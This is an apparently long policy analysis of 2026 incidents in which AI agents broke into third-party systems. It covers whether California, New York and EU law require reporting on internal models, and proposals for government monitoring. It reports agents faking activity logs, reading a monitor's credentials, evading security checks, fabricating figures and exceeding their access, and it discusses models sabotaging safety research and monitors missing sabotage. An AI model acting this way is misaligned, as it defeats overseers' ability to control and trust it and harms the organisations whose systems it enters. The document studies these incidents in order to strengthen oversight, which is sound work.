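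Early notice did not give the EU all the information it wanted, either. In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about their summer incidents because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI had apparently notified the regulator within a day, almost three months before the requests. They covered basic questions about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

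### The other incidents

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Six of these came out together on September 16. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the earliest of the six dated from October 2025, eleven months before. In that case, a model uploaded material to a public file-sharing site without asking the user. Another model searched public code for other people's access keys, tried to use throwaway email accounts, and then made up earnings figures when it could not get the real ones.

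These are much milder than a break-in, and a government would not necessarily want to be notified of each one. But the list covers such a wide range of behaviour that a fabricated spreadsheet and the intrusion into a company's servers can each count as one case.

With the September batch, OpenAI committed to publishing a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties, which would presumably have included the Medicare intrusion, go on a slower track. These commitments are about publication, but a government whose systems an agent had entered would want to know before the public did and before the company had finished writing up the case.

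Independent security researchers exposed at least one of OpenAI's incidents. In September they revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had formally reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but not the RubyGems one.

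Also in May, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over a wiki belonging to German software developers and posted about 18,000 messages on it. This too became public only in September. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the German case. The spokesperson may have meant the report on Hugging Face. Whether any of these incidents had to be reported to the EU depends on how severe an incident must be to require a report and on whether the law covers unreleased models.

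Anthropic has made similar disclosures. In April it said that an internal version of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed one of its researchers. Over the summer it disclosed that a recent model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. The Australian delay was not an isolated case, since the US State Department waited about two to five months to learn of the visa applications that Anthropic's test model had filed. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

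### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the Hugging Face attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of its agents' work, and they found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of these had joined the attack. No outsider had previously seen so much of an incident inside a developer.

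Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, with a focus on the last week. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms of the investigation. They say that, apart from removals marked in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions.

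The researchers could not read everything in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the analysis. They did not get access to the internal model that had powered most of the agents. Jackson and Ford quote Greenblatt as saying that the team's picture of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on its last visit, when it had a much fuller dataset, so another visit might have changed that picture again.

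The most serious limit on what the researchers could establish about who knew what, and when, was their scope. It excluded the May incidents in training, OpenAI's investigation and the agents' later attack on the company's own network. The researchers also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. The late-May sighting, the June 27 decision and the July 20 discovery therefore all rest on OpenAI's word. So does the August 12 date in the Medicare timeline, though the Australian government's own records support the dates from September 10 onwards. OpenAI's dates are believable because they embarrass the company, but it chose what to admit and could have left out an earlier warning or a more senior person who knew.

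### Incidents that nobody has found

The 19 published cases are not a reliable measure of how often internal models misbehave. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search old runs. For its review after the attack, the company tuned its monitors to recognise the kinds of misbehaviour it had just seen, which makes them more likely to miss other kinds. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" and that models under evaluation ran on a system that the company did not monitor by default.

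A developer that searches billions of runs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does not search, so OpenAI's long list does not show that its models are worse than Anthropic's or Meta's. To estimate how common an incident is, an outsider would need to search the training records too. According to The Decoder, METR has asked for independent investigators to have that kind of access.

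The table probably understates the delays, because it includes only incidents that somebody has discovered. If an agent entered a government system in June 2026 and the discovery takes two years, the case will not count toward the average delay until 2028. This may also partly explain why most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June. By October 16, the company had had little time to discover any incidents from September.

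## Do existing laws reach a model that is never released?

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to announce its part in the Hugging Face attack. Two laws in force in December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, apply to companies that train the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act will also apply to them from January 1, 2027. All three laws address internal use to some extent, but it is doubtful that any would require a company to report what OpenAI's unreleased model did.

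### Laws modelled on products

Product laws usually impose duties when a product is sold, because ordinary products seldom endanger the public before then. The sale also gives officials a date to work from and a product that will change little afterward. Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in AI laws, arguing that these laws have inherited the same assumptions and that the assumptions do not hold for internal models.

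One problem is that the laws' scope is unclear. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both call for a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. If a dozen engineers use a model to run thousands of agents, the use is small by headcount but very large by the amount of work done.

Another gap is that an assessment describes a model at one moment. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, none would have required a new disclosure.

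Governments also have much less information than developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a bill in the US Senate, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But to know which companies the law covers, officials would need facts such as how much computing each company used for training, and they could often get those facts only by asking the company.

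### What SB 53 requires on internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which OpenAI easily exceeds. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack very probably exceeds the computing threshold, because the count includes the training of any earlier model that the developer built it from.

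A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use and from models that get around oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Under the statute, the developer may instead choose any other "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing, an option repeated on the office's page for submitting reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

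Kwon and Casper somewhat overstate the problem with "extensively", because the word affects only the review before wide internal use. A company must send summaries however little it uses the model. The bigger weakness is that it has to summarise only the assessments it makes, so a company that makes none has no summaries to send. That company would probably be violating its safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, but it wrote the framework itself. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a duty gives companies an incentive to skip assessments or make them less rigorous, unless the law sets minimum standards.

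The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The statute lets the office forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. So CAISI, the federal testing centre, has no obvious way to get them through California. OpenAI may have described the research model in a summary in the spring of 2026, but nobody outside the company and the office could check.

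### Was the Hugging Face attack a "critical safety incident"?

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
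- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments narrowed the list by limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

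The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so only the deception clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena analyzed that clause in July and thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. Their main doubt was about catastrophic risk, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises that risk a little, and this attack was a long way from mass injury or destruction.

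Evidence published in late August strengthens the case for coverage, because the reported conduct looks much like deceiving the developer. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. According to The Next Web, they also read the credentials of the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert, and evaded automated security checks at both companies.

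A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the attack showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of that risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, if they could do damage on the scale the law requires. Hundreds of agents broke into a company unprompted and took full control of at least one of its production servers, which is some evidence that a much more damaging attack is possible.

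On August 10, 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The exception in California's law covers only a test designed to elicit the deception itself. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception too broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

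Even if the attack had been reportable, California would not have learned much. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents were connected to the attack, so its report would have been due by August 4. The state's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved. OpenAI's public announcement of July 21 contained more information than the form asks for.

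A reporting deadline would have mattered more in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team had documented that intrusion by August 12, so a 15-day deadline counted from then would have fallen on August 27, two weeks before the company emailed Australia. But the report would have gone to California's government, and on the known facts the intrusion doesn't fit any of the four categories.

### SB 53's first year

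*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them because companies hold most of the expertise. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

So far, compliance has been taken on trust much more than it has been verified. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

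The most specific allegation of a violation came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group outside government. In a framework published in May, OpenAI promises to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the documents for GPT-5.6's preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). The group alleges at least three violations, each of which could carry a penalty of up to $1 million. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It did assess the models under a separate framework of its own, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't cover loss of control.

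The Midas Project could make this comparison because OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, when it releases a model. SB 53 does not require a public report for a model that stays inside the company. If OpenAI had failed to assess the research model as its framework promises, a watchdog could not have discovered the failure in the same way.

Singer and colleagues treat much of California's system as unfinished. The state still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. It also needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Singer and colleagues are sympathetic to the law, and one of them now works at the Office of Emergency Services, but they don't present the reporting rules as adequate.

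Starting January 1, 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If companies apply the threshold as the office did in August, the first summary could be very short.

### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She had objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act close to California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the act did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents.

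New York's RAISE Act will require the same frameworks and quarterly summaries on internal use as California's law. Arnold and Llerena note that New York, California and Illinois (in SB 315) define a critical safety incident identically. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore raise the same question about deception in New York next year. If the attack did qualify, the developer would have 72 hours to report it under the RAISE Act, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

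The RAISE Act requires large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew the registration every two years. Kwon and Casper point out that officials will then know which companies to ask, but not which internal models those companies have.

The department can also write rules without waiting for the legislature. It might define "extensively", or ask for more than a short statement about an incident. Arnold and Llerena think states will probably need this power, because the incidents worth reporting will change as people learn which abilities and uses of AI matter most.

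The law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". That clearly includes a model sold to the public there. Whether it covers an internal-only model could depend on whether any of the developer's staff built or ran the model in New York, which officials would have to learn from the developer.

### Two readings of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats models and systems separately. Heron's weights are a model, and they become a system when connected to the developer's code and given tools. The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", include securing the model and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

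The clause that sets out the Act's scope mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them "on the market". The Next Web concluded that the reporting duty might not cover the Hugging Face attack, because the model that carried out most of it was never on the market.

Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly. The Act also covers systems that a company has "put into service", which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use". A developer arguably does this when it connects a model to its tools and puts it to work for its staff. Under Recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Hardly any internal model does useful work without tools, so on this reading the Act covers most models that a developer relies on internally.

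Recitals explain an EU law and guide courts, but they do not create duties by themselves. Recital 97 goes on to exempt a developer's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

The Act's exclusions for research are the main difficulty for the broader reading. The Act exempts systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this covers a model built to study deception, for example, but not one that speeds up commercial development. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a system before anyone markets it or puts it into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which is binding, unlike a recital,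 leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The broader reading fits the text better for a model like Heron in January. Engineers were relying on Heron to write code for the company, which is hard to describe as research into Heron. The references to "own use" and systemic risk would also have little effect if a developer could avoid the Act by never selling a model.

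The narrower reading fits the Hugging Face model better, because OpenAI was training and testing the model and the break-in happened during a test. The text leaves open whether a model that OpenAI never meant to release could remain "before" the market forever. The answer might also change if the few employees who used the model did ordinary work with it. Location is another obstacle, because the Act's definition concerns own use in the Union and the test probably ran elsewhere.

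The Commission could more easily base its argument on GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the agents ran on. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that summer. If Sol was on the European market by the time of the attack, OpenAI had to report Sol's part in a serious incident, even if the research model was exempt. OpenAI may have formally reported the attack to the AI Office for this reason, so the report doesn't settle which reading is right.

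The EU's Code of Practice details how developers that sign it can comply with the Act, but it does not widen the Act's scope. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report serious incidents, such as major cybersecurity breaches, even if they never release the model. But they have to send the AI Office a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For an internal-only model, Kwon and Casper expect the office to receive mainly a "high-level description" of the company's safety processes, and then reports of any serious incidents.

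### Washington's unfinished proposals

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. AIREA, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would probably require OpenAI to give the Department of Energy an internal model's code and weights on request. The bill would also ban developers that don't comply from deploying their models, but the ban would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore ignore the department's requests without triggering the ban, as long as it did not release the model.

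CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to states that try to regulate the most capable models, even as Michigan and Massachusetts consider bills similar to California's SB 53. A weak federal law that overrode SB 53 could leave governments with less information about internal models than California gets now.

This is how the laws and AIREA would apply to the research model behind most of the attack:

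| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Duty that could apply to an internal-only model | The Hugging Face research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, risk summaries | In force | Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Probably covered, but the summaries are confidential |
| SB 53, incident reports | In force | Report within 15 days of discovery | Arguable under the deception clause; the state decided it was not covered |
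| RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Too early; the same doubts would arise in 2027 |
| EU AI Act | In force | Report serious incidents, if internal use counts as putting a system into service | Probably exempt as research; GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to cover |
| AIREA | Bill | Hand over code and weights on request | Probably covered, but with no effective sanction |

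### Legal consequences of the attack

OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 53, asked the state on August 21 to strengthen the law. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could get past a "third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

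That wording covers the Hugging Face attack, in which agents downloaded four private code repositories. It probably also covers the Medicare intrusion, if the internal program files that the agent read count as confidential. It apparently would not cover the German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with messages, since posting messages does not by itself expose confidential information. It also would not cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network, because that network does not belong to a third party. OpenAI separately asked for stronger rules to stop models from getting around internal security.

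The legislature seems not to have changed SB 53 in the last ten days of its session. It did pass two laws on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813, which made California the third state with an official system for independent organisations to verify AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. The requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the trouble in August.

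State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. Wiener was running for Congress when he made this claim and had an interest in being proved right. But regular audits might have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to ask about the agents its staff saw on the internet in May.

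Prosecutors have tried to get the missing details through subpoenas. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that he has issued a subpoena, as Alabama's attorney general did in August. A subpoena can demand emails and logs that an SB 53 report would never contain. But it doesn't help prosecutors discover an incident, because they must already know that something happened.

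The European Commission made formal requests for information in October. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. If it opens them, it will probably have to take a position on how the Act applies to models in testing.

### The case for keeping the laws narrow

Developers run a great many experiments on unfinished models, and many of those models behave badly, sometimes because researchers are trying to make them. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a broad definition of internal use could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. A model may also work for the company in the same week that researchers are testing it, which makes it hard to separate research from use.

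A broad duty to report could overwhelm the people who read the reports. OpenAI reviewed billions of past runs after the July attack. If even a tiny fraction of such runs produced a report, a state emergency office would have to find the next Medicare intrusion among thousands of trivial cases. Reporting would also burden companies, and OpenAI can bear that more easily than a smaller competitor. California's $500 million revenue threshold partly addresses this problem.

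Companies also have good reason to worry about confidentiality. A detailed report on an internal model could reveal training methods to a competitor, or help a thief learn which model is worth stealing and how well the company guards it. Kwon and Casper respond that regulators in banking, nuclear power and medicine have long had ways to check confidential information without publishing it. Doing the same for AI would require secure facilities and expert staff, and a state that has just started collecting summaries may have neither.

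Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce these burdens. A company could send a short notice while it deals with an incident and a full report afterwards. It could report less urgent matters periodically, combining and anonymizing its cases so that a developer that looks hard for problems does not suffer for finding them.

The argument about protecting research is much weaker once a model has entered someone else's computers. No legitimate experiment requires this, and it happens rarely enough that officials could read every report. A duty to report only these cases would not affect ordinary research, and OpenAI's proposal is close to this. But such a duty would not cover a model that quietly sabotages its developer's own safety research, because the model can do that without entering anyone else's computers.

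## What monitoring would show governments what happens inside developers?

To find a model that sabotages research without touching anyone else's computers, a government would need information from inside the developer before anything had visibly gone wrong. Proposals for getting this information fall into six groups: written reports, measures of how much of AI research is automated, tests that aren't tied to a release, officials on site, figures on computing power, and tips from employees.

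They all face the problem that officials have to know a system exists before they can ask about it, and for an internal-only model, usually only the developer can tell them. Even if a law had let officials demand any document about Heron in February, they could not have used it, because nobody in government had heard of Heron. An instrument that only lets officials ask questions is therefore less useful than one that also lets them learn of systems they didn't know about.

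### A quarterly report from Heron's developer

Large developers must already send California a quarterly summary of any risk assessment they make of internal use, but the state doesn't list the facts a summary should contain. Charnock and colleagues offer such a list. A developer would answer four categories of questions about its internal models every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. The questions below are shortened from theirs. The answers are fictional and cover Heron's first three months of use.

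| Category | Question | Answer at the end of March |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the model relate to your public ones? | It is a new model with no public version |
| Capabilities | Where do its abilities differ most? | It completes 7 of 10 simulated network attacks; our public model completes 3 |
| Usage | What does it do? | Writes code, runs experiments, grades training data for its successor |
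| Usage | How long does it work without human steering? | Usually 3 hours; the longest run lasted 4 days |
| Usage | How many changes to your training code does a human expert review? | 35%; another model screens the rest |
| Safety mitigations | What watches it? | A monitor reads all its logs on the main cluster; we have no monitor on the research cluster |
| Safety mitigations | How did you test the monitor? | We told Heron to attempt 200 acts of sabotage; the monitor caught 164 |
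| Governance | What do you prohibit? | Changing its own weights; starting a large training run without approval |
| Governance | Who has access? | 900 employees, of whom 40 can use a helpful-only version |

An official reading this would learn of Heron at least a month before government testers got access to it, and would have some idea what to ask next. The monitor missed 36 of the 200 attempts at sabotage, and nothing at all watches the research cluster. (OpenAI may have had a similar blind spot before the Hugging Face attack.)

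If a developer will answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would keep four: which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how the abilities of its internal and public models differ, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the work on its training code a human expert reviews.

The obvious weakness is that the company writes the report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to verify, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, since a false written answer could later count against them. That deters lying only if somebody eventually checks the report against the facts. Honest reports can also be wrong. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. Before then, Anthropic could have given a government a sincere but mistaken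 account of how well its monitoring worked.

Most of the work comes at the start, when the company has to identify which models it uses internally and where. After that it can draw on test results and safety documents that it produces anyway. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company has and how long each has run, but gave those questions a lower priority. That is probably the wrong choice for a government. A complete list of internal models is the part of the report from which officials would learn that a system exists, and the company must compile one anyway. If the company leaves a model off the list, it has also made a false statement, which prosecutors can act on.

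Besides exposing trade secrets, these reports could intensify competition. If one company was known to be moving its computing power into internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only a high-level summary and sending the details in confidence to regulators or trusted auditors.

But then the government's files would describe the weak points of every leading developer, and foreign spies would want to read them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects developers' model weights and research advances to become more valuable to intelligence services as AI takes over more of the research. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off for auditors, who can judge a company better if they see more technical material but can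 also leak more of it. Its remedies include tiers of access and "clean rooms" for handling sensitive documents. A regulator could similarly read the most sensitive answers, such as whether a developer has an unmonitored research cluster, on the company's premises and take away only its conclusions.

Bills in Congress would move some of this reporting to the federal level. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its wording is close to California's, so without a list of required facts it would probably produce equally vague reports. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on another measure in September, which would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure.

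### How much of the research does AI do?

A report on Heron describes one model. Governments might also want to know whether the company as a whole is handing its research over to machines, since that could make every later model arrive faster and with less human checking. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, and suggest four of them for confidential reporting to governments:

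- **AI's part in major decisions.** When managers approve a training run or divide up computing power, they record whether AI proposed the options, made the recommendation they adopted, or only drafted the memo.
- **Subversion incidents.** The company counts the cases in which AI tried to sabotage experiments, plant flaws in code or hide its misbehaviour, and grades how serious each was.
- **Distribution of computing.** The company breaks down its computing by purpose, such as training, experiments, internal use and service to customers.
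- **Capital share.** The company divides what it spends on computing for research by everything it spends on research.

The capital share is the easiest of these to produce, because companies already record their spending. Suppose Heron's developer spends $6 billion on computing for research, $1.5 billion on staff and $0.5 billion on everything else. Its capital share is 6/8, or 75%. If it doubles its computing budget the next year and keeps its other spending the same, the share rises to 12/14, or about 86%.

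The share could have risen because machines were replacing researchers, but it would have risen just as much if the price of computing had doubled and the research had stayed the same. One very large training run could also explain the rise. Chan and colleagues therefore want officials to read the measures together. Automation becomes a more likely explanation if most of the extra computing went into running models for the company's own staff.

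The count of subversion incidents is harder to interpret because, like OpenAI's list of published cases, it grows when a company looks harder.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes making reporting on automation compulsory. Companies would file a report each quarter and another within four business days of discovering a material change, a timetable borrowed from the reports that American public companies file for investors. They would have to give figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI's output that a human examines. They would also report whether staff can intervene before one AI's work feeds into the next stage, and whether the output arrives slowly enough for anyone to check it properly. Companies would face penalties for knowingly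 false statements, but a truthful disclosure alone would not be held against them. In October, as DiMolfetta reported, the group was again urging Washington to require such disclosure.

The Institute for Progress prefers that companies publish such information and opposes a legal mandate for most of it. It argues that leading American and Chinese developers already know most of the industry's general technical facts, so publication would give little away. Publication would help outside researchers, but companies that choose what to publish tend to choose flattering figures. A government would learn more from a confidential figure that every company calculated the same way.

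Any such figure may come too late, since Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures record automation that has already happened. Progress may also not speed up in proportion to automation. If AI does 95% of the research tasks at a company but people still decide which questions to pursue, the AI's work piles up waiting for their decisions, and progress speeds up only modestly. When AI takes over the last 5%, the measure rises by only five percentage points, but progress might accelerate dramatically.

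The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, tries to get around this by requiring a company to report an internal model that, unprompted, has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Such a report would come earlier than a count of finished work. However, several developers' current models arguably fit that description already. If so, those developers would routinely file a notice for each new model, and officials would get little warning from it, though they would still learn that the model exists.

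### Testing before first use, or by the calendar

If government testers had examined Heron in January, they would have known what it could do before engineers spent four months relying on it. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test models for scheming before using them internally, and send the relevant agencies a system card then as well. In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Anthropic has shown that a company can pause at this stage. It set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before opening Claude Mythos Preview to wide internal use, though a government would need longer.

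Deciding when internal use begins is difficult. Researchers constantly try out half-trained versions, partly to see whether the training is working. If a rule covered every such trial, officials would end up testing models that the company abandons a week later. Waiting until use is "wide" would raise the same problem as California's word "extensively".

Officials could avoid the definition by testing, on fixed dates, whichever model was then the most capable in use, as METR did in its pilot with four companies. But the whole period when a model is available only inside its developer can fall between two test dates. Mythos Preview spent 42 days inside Anthropic before any outsider had access to it. If tests took place every 90 days, the chance of one falling within that period would be 42/90, or about 47%, whereas with monthly tests at least one would certainly have fallen within it.

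Monthly tests would also be expensive. Gomez and colleagues compare three kinds of audit, and rate direct examination of a model as the most costly and disruptive and the quickest to go out of date. Audits of the surrounding controls, such as logging and access, stay valid longer. Audits of who makes decisions and who can overrule them are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but reveal least about what a model can do. A sensible compromise might be a full test each quarter, with a notice and a shorter test whenever a new model is used outside a small research team. If tests only followed a schedule, officials would still depend on the developer to say truthfully which model was its best.

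Companies may not want officials to handle their newest weights, and governments may want to keep classified tests from companies. Confidential computing could help with both. In principle, the model and the test run together inside a sealed part of a chip, which issues a signed record of the software it ran, so neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. It required an estimated 5% or less of extra computing, and the main expense was legal agreements and code review. But AVERI could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services signed and checked the record, so a government would still have to trust Google for part of the result.

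Test results also give the government a reason to interfere, sometimes for reasons that might have little to do with safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. If officials could also delay internal use, they could slow a company's research to punish it or help a rival. Under the group's plan, an emergency order to stop work would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits would restrain formal orders, but they wouldn't stop someone from leaking an embarrassing result at a damaging time. Keeping the testers at some distance from politicians would help prevent such leaks, which is a reason to worry about CAISSI's staff reporting informally to a White House office.

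### Putting officials on site

The Institute for Progress wants CAISSI to place some of its staff inside the leading developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a standing team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest American banks. Such examiners follow one institution for years, reading its internal papers and questioning its staff, so they can notice when its explanation this quarter doesn't fit the one it gave last quarter.

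American nuclear plants are the other familiar example of monitoring. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have offices at the plants and can watch the work without an appointment. Their job is easier because a reactor is too large to hide, needs a licence before it starts and changes slowly. A developer can start using a new AI model internally in an afternoon, and an inspector walking around the office would see no difference.

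An AI examiner's job would therefore be more like a bank examiner's, since both look for danger mainly in records. The examiner would need to see the list of who can use which model, the schedule for the computing clusters, the monitoring alerts and the logs behind them. Heron's name would appear in several of these records in January, so examiners could find it even if nobody had told the government, provided that they could search the records freely and didn't have to request each one by name. They could also search the logs for behaviour that the company's own monitors had missed, which no written report could contain.

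An examiner working inside a developer's offices could still miss what is happening there. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July 5 alert hadn't heard about the message board that another team had seen, and a government examiner might not have heard about it either. AI examiners would also start without the standard accounts and long history of failures that bank examiners rely on.

The Institute for Progress suggests giving CAISSI 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, or about $457,000 per employee including overheads. At that rate, placing five examiners at each of the five leading American developers would cost about $11 million a year. That is a small fraction of what the developers themselves spend, but more than CAISSI's entire current budget.

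The more serious worry is capture, in which an overseer gradually comes to see things the company's way. Examiners depend on the company's staff for explanations, and may hope for a job there at several times their salary. Supervision can also be weak without corruption. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023, and the Fed later concluded that they had not pushed hard enough for fixes. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes rotating examiners between companies and restricting their moves into the industry. Both rules seem worth having, although rotation also removes examiners just as they are learning how a company works.

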